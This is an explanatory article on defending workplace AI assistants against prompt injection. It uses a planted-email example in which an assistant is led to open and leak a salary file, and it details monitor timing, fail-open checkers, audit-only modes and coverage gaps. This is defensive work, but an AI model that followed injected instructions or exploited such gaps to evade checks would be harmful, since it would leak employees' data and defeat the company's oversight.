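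A decoy tool can raise an alarm earlier, because the host receives the call and the tool has no real data to return. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) adds a detector of this type to prompt-shield, an open-source security library. The detector has twenty unit tests but isn't yet part of the paper's benchmark comparison. Unit tests can show that the code responds to a call, but not how often a misled assistant would call the decoy or how often a legitimate task would trigger the alarm.

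### Tests with language models

The most direct evidence comes from *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), in which language models attacked a mock records service containing invented data. The service had a real weakness, a debug page that revealed a working key. In the first experiment, Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a false key. A model with 9.7 billion parameters never requested them. It read the real key from the debug page and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran only one session for each of two decoy set-ups, but that is enough to show that an attacker with an easier route can ignore a decoy.

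For the second experiment, Ghifiardi put the false key on the debug page itself and used a model with 4 billion parameters. Each condition had 20 sessions:

| Debug page | Real records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the measured protection came from removing the real key. The decoy only identified the attacker and triggered a 15-minute block. The test favoured the decoy because the instructions told the model which pages to look at. With 20 sessions, the true export rate under either defence could be as high as about 16%.

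Ghifiardi also tested the response against an attacker holding a valid token, as a thief would. The attacker logged in to a decoy server, and a gateway refused its next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate program using the same service completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single run, but it suggests a decoy can cut off a stolen token quickly without disturbing other users.

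Decoys that adapt to the attacker may be harder to ignore. AgentSnare, for example, adds false files and services during an attack, based on what the attacker has done so far. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* says AgentSnare's developers reported no successful attack on the real target in three attempts at each of 15 test tasks. But attackers can learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) mentions a study that let attacking models skip machines they suspected were decoys, and the survey *SoK* (2025) describes a language-model system that automatically looks for weaknesses in decoys.

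Ghifiardi's experiments used small models in a laboratory that set out to attack a server. An assistant misled by a supplier's email instead has one narrow instruction and may go straight to the salary file, so even a folder full of decoys might not catch it. The experiments don't measure how often such an assistant would open a decoy.

### When an honest search finds the decoy

Decoys rely on honest users leaving them alone, but an assistant may not. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate model already had the correct key in its instructions. It still visited the debug page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and was blocked. In another test, a legitimate model encountered the decoy but didn't use it.

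Broad searches make assistants more likely to retrieve decoys by accident. A decoy that matches "salary" closely enough to attract an attacker will also turn up when payroll staff search for salaries. If a company's assistants run 4,000 searches a day and the decoy appears in the results of 0.5% of them, the security team gets 20 false alarms daily. The decoy's invented figures could also end up in somebody's report.

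The company can reduce false alarms by ignoring a decoy's appearances in search results and raising the alarm only when the assistant opens the whole file. It can also leave the decoy out of the index, which prevents most accidental access but hides the decoy from a misled assistant that searches the same index. The alarm would still go off if a thief used a stolen token to copy the whole folder. Backup software and the crawlers that fill the index also open every file, so the company has to exempt them, and a thief who steals a crawler's token gets the same exemption.

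Decoy credentials avoid much of this trouble because the alarm goes off only when someone tries to log in with one, not when an assistant reads it in a search result. Ghifiardi still regards the use of a decoy as strong evidence but not proof, and recommends a response that is narrow and easy to reverse. In the payroll case, the company could pause the employee's file connector for 15 minutes and ask her what she was working on. If the same request had also read outside email, the security team would know which messages to check first.

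## Whether the alarm comes before the data is read

A 15-minute pause on the employee's file connector protects the salary file only if it starts before the file is opened. In the payroll example, there is very little time to start it. The table compares the timing of the attack's steps with the delays of different kinds of monitoring. The times marked as assumed are invented, since a model's speed depends on the request and on how busy the service is.

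| Time | What happens | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The employee asks for a summary of suppliers' email | Assumed |
| 09:14:04 | The assistant fetches 14 emails | Assumed |
| 09:14:08 | The model proposes a search for "salary" | Assumed |
| 09:14:09 | An inline check has to answer by now, or the file may open | Copilot Studio's one-second limit |
| 09:14:15 | The answer appears, with the salaries in a link | Assumed |
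| 10:14 to 10:44 | Staff can find the read in the audit log | Microsoft's typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes |
| Up to 10:49 | An automatic rule that runs every five minutes finds it | The interval of one Elastic rule |

Microsoft says records from core services such as Exchange and SharePoint take 60 to 90 minutes to arrive, and those from other services may take longer. It doesn't guarantee a time. Elastic's *M365 Defender Alerts Signal*, a rule that searches stored Microsoft 365 records, runs every five minutes and looks back nine minutes each time. A company that writes a similar rule should count those nine minutes from when a record arrives, because a rule that counts from the event would miss a record that arrives an hour late.

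Some logs are faster. In one informal test of Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, the investigator ogmini (2025) found that new sign-ins appeared in the log after about four minutes. That is still far too slow for an attack that takes 13 seconds.

After-the-fact detection is much more likely to work against a slow thief. An alarm on the Drift thieves' first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account would have come days before the export, even if the log ran 90 minutes behind.

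Product descriptions don't always make clear which kind of detection a company is buying. Microsoft (2026) uses "near real-time protection" for a check that can block an action before it runs, but Microsoft also uses "near-real-time" for alerts based on logged activity. A buyer can learn more by asking the vendor whether a tool call waits for the check to finish.

### The one-second check in Copilot Studio

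Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building custom assistants. A company that uses it can connect an outside checker, which may be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or a program of its own. If the payroll assistant ran on Copilot Studio, the salary search would go like this:

1. Copilot Studio holds the call and sends the checker the employee's message, the recent conversation, the results of earlier tools, and the proposed tool and search terms. It can also send the model's stated reason for choosing the tool.
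2. The checker has one second to reply with "allow" or "block".
3. If the checker allows the call, the search runs and the employee notices nothing. If it blocks the call, the assistant stops and tells her.

Microsoft says the same check runs before the assistant searches its knowledge sources. Copilot Studio skips the check for older "classic" agents, which follow fixed conversation flows.

The checker therefore receives both the request about suppliers and the search for "salary", but its vendor decides how much of this to use. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, the documentation for a CrowdStrike checker called AIDR, says that AIDR analyzes only the tool's name and inputs, so it would probably treat a payroll employee's search for "salary" as normal.

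The one-second deadline also limits which methods a checker can use. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model would miss it, taking about 1.3 seconds for the 14 emails, but the smaller one would finish with time to spare. Methods that re-run the assistant's model for each call would probably be too slow.

When Microsoft introduced the feature in September 2025, it said the agent would continue if no response arrived in time. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real-Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) described the same behaviour.

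The current documentation is less consistent about what happens when a checker answers too late or returns an error. Microsoft's setup guide describes a setting for these cases called "Set error behavior". The agent continues by default, but an administrator can choose "Block the query" instead. A note further down the same guide and Microsoft's guide for developers of checkers both mention only the old behaviour, in which the tool runs if no answer arrives within a second. According to Pangea, Copilot Studio applies whichever setting the administrator chose.

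The default is still to continue. The blocking option probably works for late answers too, since Microsoft's description of the setting includes them and a vendor that has to meet the deadline agrees. The contradictory notes may be out of date. A company can find out whether late answers are blocked by connecting a test assistant to a checker set to wait two seconds before answering.

Microsoft's own examples show that a check before every call doesn't always stop the read. In one example where it does, a finance assistant automatically processes invoices that arrive by email. A hidden instruction tells it to search its knowledge base for unrelated sensitive information and send the results to the attacker. Defender blocks the search, so the assistant never reads the information.

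In the other example, an insider plants instructions in a SharePoint document. The assistant finds and reads a sensitive file that the insider can't open, and Defender steps in only when the assistant tries to email the contents to the attacker. Microsoft doesn't explain why Defender let the assistant read the file. Perhaps opening SharePoint files looked normal because that was the assistant's job, while emailing a strange address did not. Both examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often Defender would succeed at either point.

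A security team can also miss a successful block. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that if the company hasn't connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, Defender still blocks, but no alerts appear in its portal. The employee would get a message about the block, but the security team might never learn that the same email was in other people's mailboxes.

### Employees' machines and the Agent 365 gateway

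For assistants that run on an employee's own computer, Microsoft offers a preview feature in Defender for Endpoint, its security software for individual machines. The feature uses hooks, points where the assistant's program pauses and passes data to another program. Microsoft lists two supported assistants, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, both for programmers. Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response afterwards.

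If the payroll assistant worked this way, the first useful check would be on the mailbox's response, because that contains the planted email. A block there would come before the model proposed the salary search. Defender could check again when the model proposed the search. A check on the file store's response would come too late to prevent the read, although it might still stop the model from using the figures.

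Defender can also run in audit mode, where it raises an alert but lets the action continue. Microsoft advises companies to start this way and review the alerts for one to two weeks before turning on blocking. That is sensible with a new detector, but Defender would not block an attack during those weeks and would mark the alert "Informational".

Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for managing a company's AI assistants. Its gateway covers Microsoft's own MCP servers for Microsoft 365 data and any others the company registers. Trent explains in *Runtime Protection for Agents* that Microsoft Defender evaluates both calls and responses at the gateway. In a follow-up post, Trent notes that the default rule only records what it detects. An administrator has to write a custom rule to block anything.

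Administrators may have to set up their blocking rules again. Microsoft warned customers that their existing Agent 365 blocking rules would stop blocking on 1 July 2026 unless they defined new ones on a different settings page. A company that missed the notice could have lost its inline protection without changing anything itself. The same update replaced the alerts from those rules with entries in a searchable table, so a company that wants alerts has to write a query for them. Regularly testing the rules with a harmless call that they should block would reveal both problems.

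| | Copilot Studio with an outside checker | Defender on employees' machines | Agent 365 gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a call before it runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks what a tool returns | The checker receives it with the next proposed call | Yes | Yes |
| After a detection | The checker tells Copilot Studio to block the call | Defender blocks or only records, depending on the mode | Defender records by default and blocks under a custom rule |
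| Main gap | Classic agents | Assistants without supported hooks | Calls to unregistered servers |

### When the checker doesn't answer

Whenever the checker fails, allowing calls to continue may let an attack through, but stopping them means employees can't use much of their assistant.

Suppose a company's assistants make 1,000,000 calls a day, 20 of them hostile, and the checker times out on 0.1% of calls, or 1,000 a day. If the timeouts are random, they include a hostile call once every 50 days on average. Stopping every call that times out would then mean stopping 50,000 calls to block one attack, which would be hard to justify for most data.

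But timeouts probably aren't random, because long emails take longer to check and so time out more often than short ones. In a one-hour outage, all of the calls, about 42,000, would go through unchecked, and an attacker who keeps trying may happen to reach the assistant during that hour.

The company doesn't have to make the same choice for every assistant. Copilot Studio lets administrators configure the checker separately for each environment, a group of assistants and other resources that they manage together. They could put the payroll assistant in an environment that blocks calls when the checker fails, and the cafeteria menu assistant in one that lets them through. Either way, they should count the timeouts and raise an alarm if the number jumps.

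On employees' machines, this choice may be made in a configuration file. The file pisinger describes in *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* allows Defender's scanner 12 seconds at each hook. If the scanner is missing, the command does nothing, so the assistant would presumably continue without a check.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If h is the share of calls that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

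share of alarms that are real = d·h / (d·h + f·(1 − h))

With 20 hostile calls in 1,000,000 and a 95% detection rate, the detector catches 19 attacks a day. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on f:

| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | About 10,000 | 0.19% |
| 0.4% | 19 | About 4,000 | 0.47% |
| 0.01% | 19 | About 100 | 16% |
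| 0.0019% | 19 | 19 | 50% |

Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports the 0.4% rate for an automatic check on Claude Code's actions. A connector check could do better or worse, but the figure suggests 0.01% is an ambitious target.

At 1%, nobody can investigate every alarm. If each one takes ten minutes, the day's 10,019 alarms would take about 1,670 hours, which is an eight-hour day for more than 200 people.

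Software can block a call without anyone reading the alarm. At a 1% false positive rate, the company interrupts about 526 harmless calls for every attack it stops. That is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 526 times as much harm as an interruption. This could easily be true for the salary file, but it probably isn't for most of what an assistant reads. Employees who keep losing their work will also press the company to turn the check off.

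Checking fewer calls often makes more sense. Suppose only 10,000 of the million calls touch restricted data, and all 20 hostile calls are among them. The same detector, still with a 1% false positive rate, now produces 19 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The share of real alarms rises to 16%, the same improvement as cutting the false positive rate by a factor of 100. But the company has to know which data is restricted, and this check won't detect attacks on any data the company has left out.

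### Asking the user

The host can ask the employee whether she wants a suspicious call instead of blocking it. She knows what she asked for, so she could correct many of the detector's mistakes. But people get used to clicking "approve", a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That number alone doesn't prove much, because most prompts are for safe commands. If only 20 calls in a million are hostile, even a very careful user should approve nearly every prompt.

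Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%. Testers caught roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they seem to have missed most of the commands even before they got tired.

Anthropic was using these results to justify a change to its own product, and the commands came from programming work. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test of Anthropic's automatic mode on 128 ambiguous situations, in which the mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes were file edits that bypassed the classifier. The comparison does make human approval look weak as a last defence, but it doesn't show that the classifier is reliable in general.

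If employees caught hostile connector calls at the same 13.6% rate, asking them about each flagged call would stop only about 13% of attacks, even with a detector that catches 95%. The detector would flag 19 of the 20 daily attacks, and employees would refuse two or three of those. Automatic blocking would stop all 19 but would also block about 10,000 legitimate calls.

People do seem to read some questions more carefully than others. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which describe a whole piece of work before it starts. Some of those rejections are surely about quality and not safety, but the figure still suggests that a company should ask rarely and give the employee something she can judge. It would be better to tell her that the assistant is about to open the salary file just after reading an email from outside the company, and ask whether she requested that,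 than to ask only "Allow file search?"

### Checking links, images and recipients

If the salary file is already open, the host can still stop the figures from leaving. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues that a firm rule works better on outgoing data than on incoming text, because a company can list the few places from which its assistant needs to load images but can't list every way to word a malicious instruction. Checking what leaves also works against attacks like EchoLeak, where the assistant makes no suspicious lookup.

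Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, and a browser may request an image as soon as it appears. The host therefore has to hold back each link or image until it has checked the complete address. SearchLeak worked partly because the browser loaded the image before Copilot had finished cleaning the answer.

A list of approved website names isn't enough, since some trusted services will fetch any address that someone gives them. trackr.live recommends several checks:

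- Decode the whole address, including any second address inside it, and find out where the data would end up.
- Approve the particular page or storage area that the company owns, not everything on a shared service.
- Search the decoded text for sensitive values, such as security codes.
- Treat long, random-looking strings as a minor clue.

The last check would miss a salary, which looks like any other number. It also raises false alarms, because some chart services put a whole diagram in the address, and links to cloud storage often contain long keys.

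trackr.live suggests recording what the rule would block before enforcing it. Browsers can do this through a Content Security Policy, a set of rules about where a page may load material from, which has a report-only mode. But the browser can't report a request that the assistant's provider makes from its own servers, as in ZombieAgent. An attacker can also send the data in small pieces, none of which looks suspicious. Adding up all the requests in a conversation would catch more of these, but it would also flag a dashboard that refreshes all day.

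For an outgoing message, the host can check the recipients. In Microsoft's example for developers, a user asks an assistant to email a customer, and the planned call also includes an unknown address in the BCC field. The checker blocks the call and gives that address as the reason. Judging whether a recipient belongs on an email is easier than judging whether a payroll employee should open a salary file. The check won't help if the attacker controls a recipient that the company has already approved, such as the outside server in Microsoft's invoice example.

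Copilot Studio's outside checker can inspect an email because the assistant sends it through a tool. A link in the final answer doesn't involve a tool call, so the company needs another check for links.

### What to do after an alarm

Blocking the call leaves the planted email in the context, so the model may try the salary search again if the employee sends another message in the same conversation. The company should end the conversation, keep a copy of the email for the investigation, remove it from her mailbox and anyone else's, and check whether the assistant saved anything to its memory.

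Staff should also save the relevant settings before they change them. A community guide, judeper's *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting*, lists at least 12 pieces of evidence to capture, including the setting that determines what happens when the checker fails. If that setting allowed calls to continue, earlier calls may have gone through unchecked.

Whether to revoke the access token depends on who made the call. If the host's log contains the salary search, pausing the file connector should be enough while staff investigate. If only the file store recorded the search, somebody else may have the token. The company should then revoke it immediately, along with any refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a thief may be able to use to get another access token. When staff can't tell which happened, revoking both tokens is safer, since the employee can usually reconnect her files.

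An access token may keep working for a time after it is revoked, so staff should keep watching for calls that use it. They should also replace any passwords or keys in the material the attacker reached.

An investigator needs more than the alert to work out what the assistant read. pisinger suggests asking what content entered the context, what call the assistant was about to make, whether Defender blocked the call or only recorded it, and what happened next. Trent provides queries for the Agent 365 gateway that list each tool call with its parameters.

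One of these queries matches detections with tool calls over seven days, but only by user account. It would list the payroll employee's blocked search with every call her assistants made that week, whether or not the call was related to the attack. An investigator should narrow the query to the minutes around the alarm and then read the conversation.

She also has to allow for the audit log's delay. If she searches at 09:30 and finds no sign that anyone opened the salary file, the record may not have arrived yet. She should search again after 10:44, and again later in the day, before she tells anyone that the salaries are safe.
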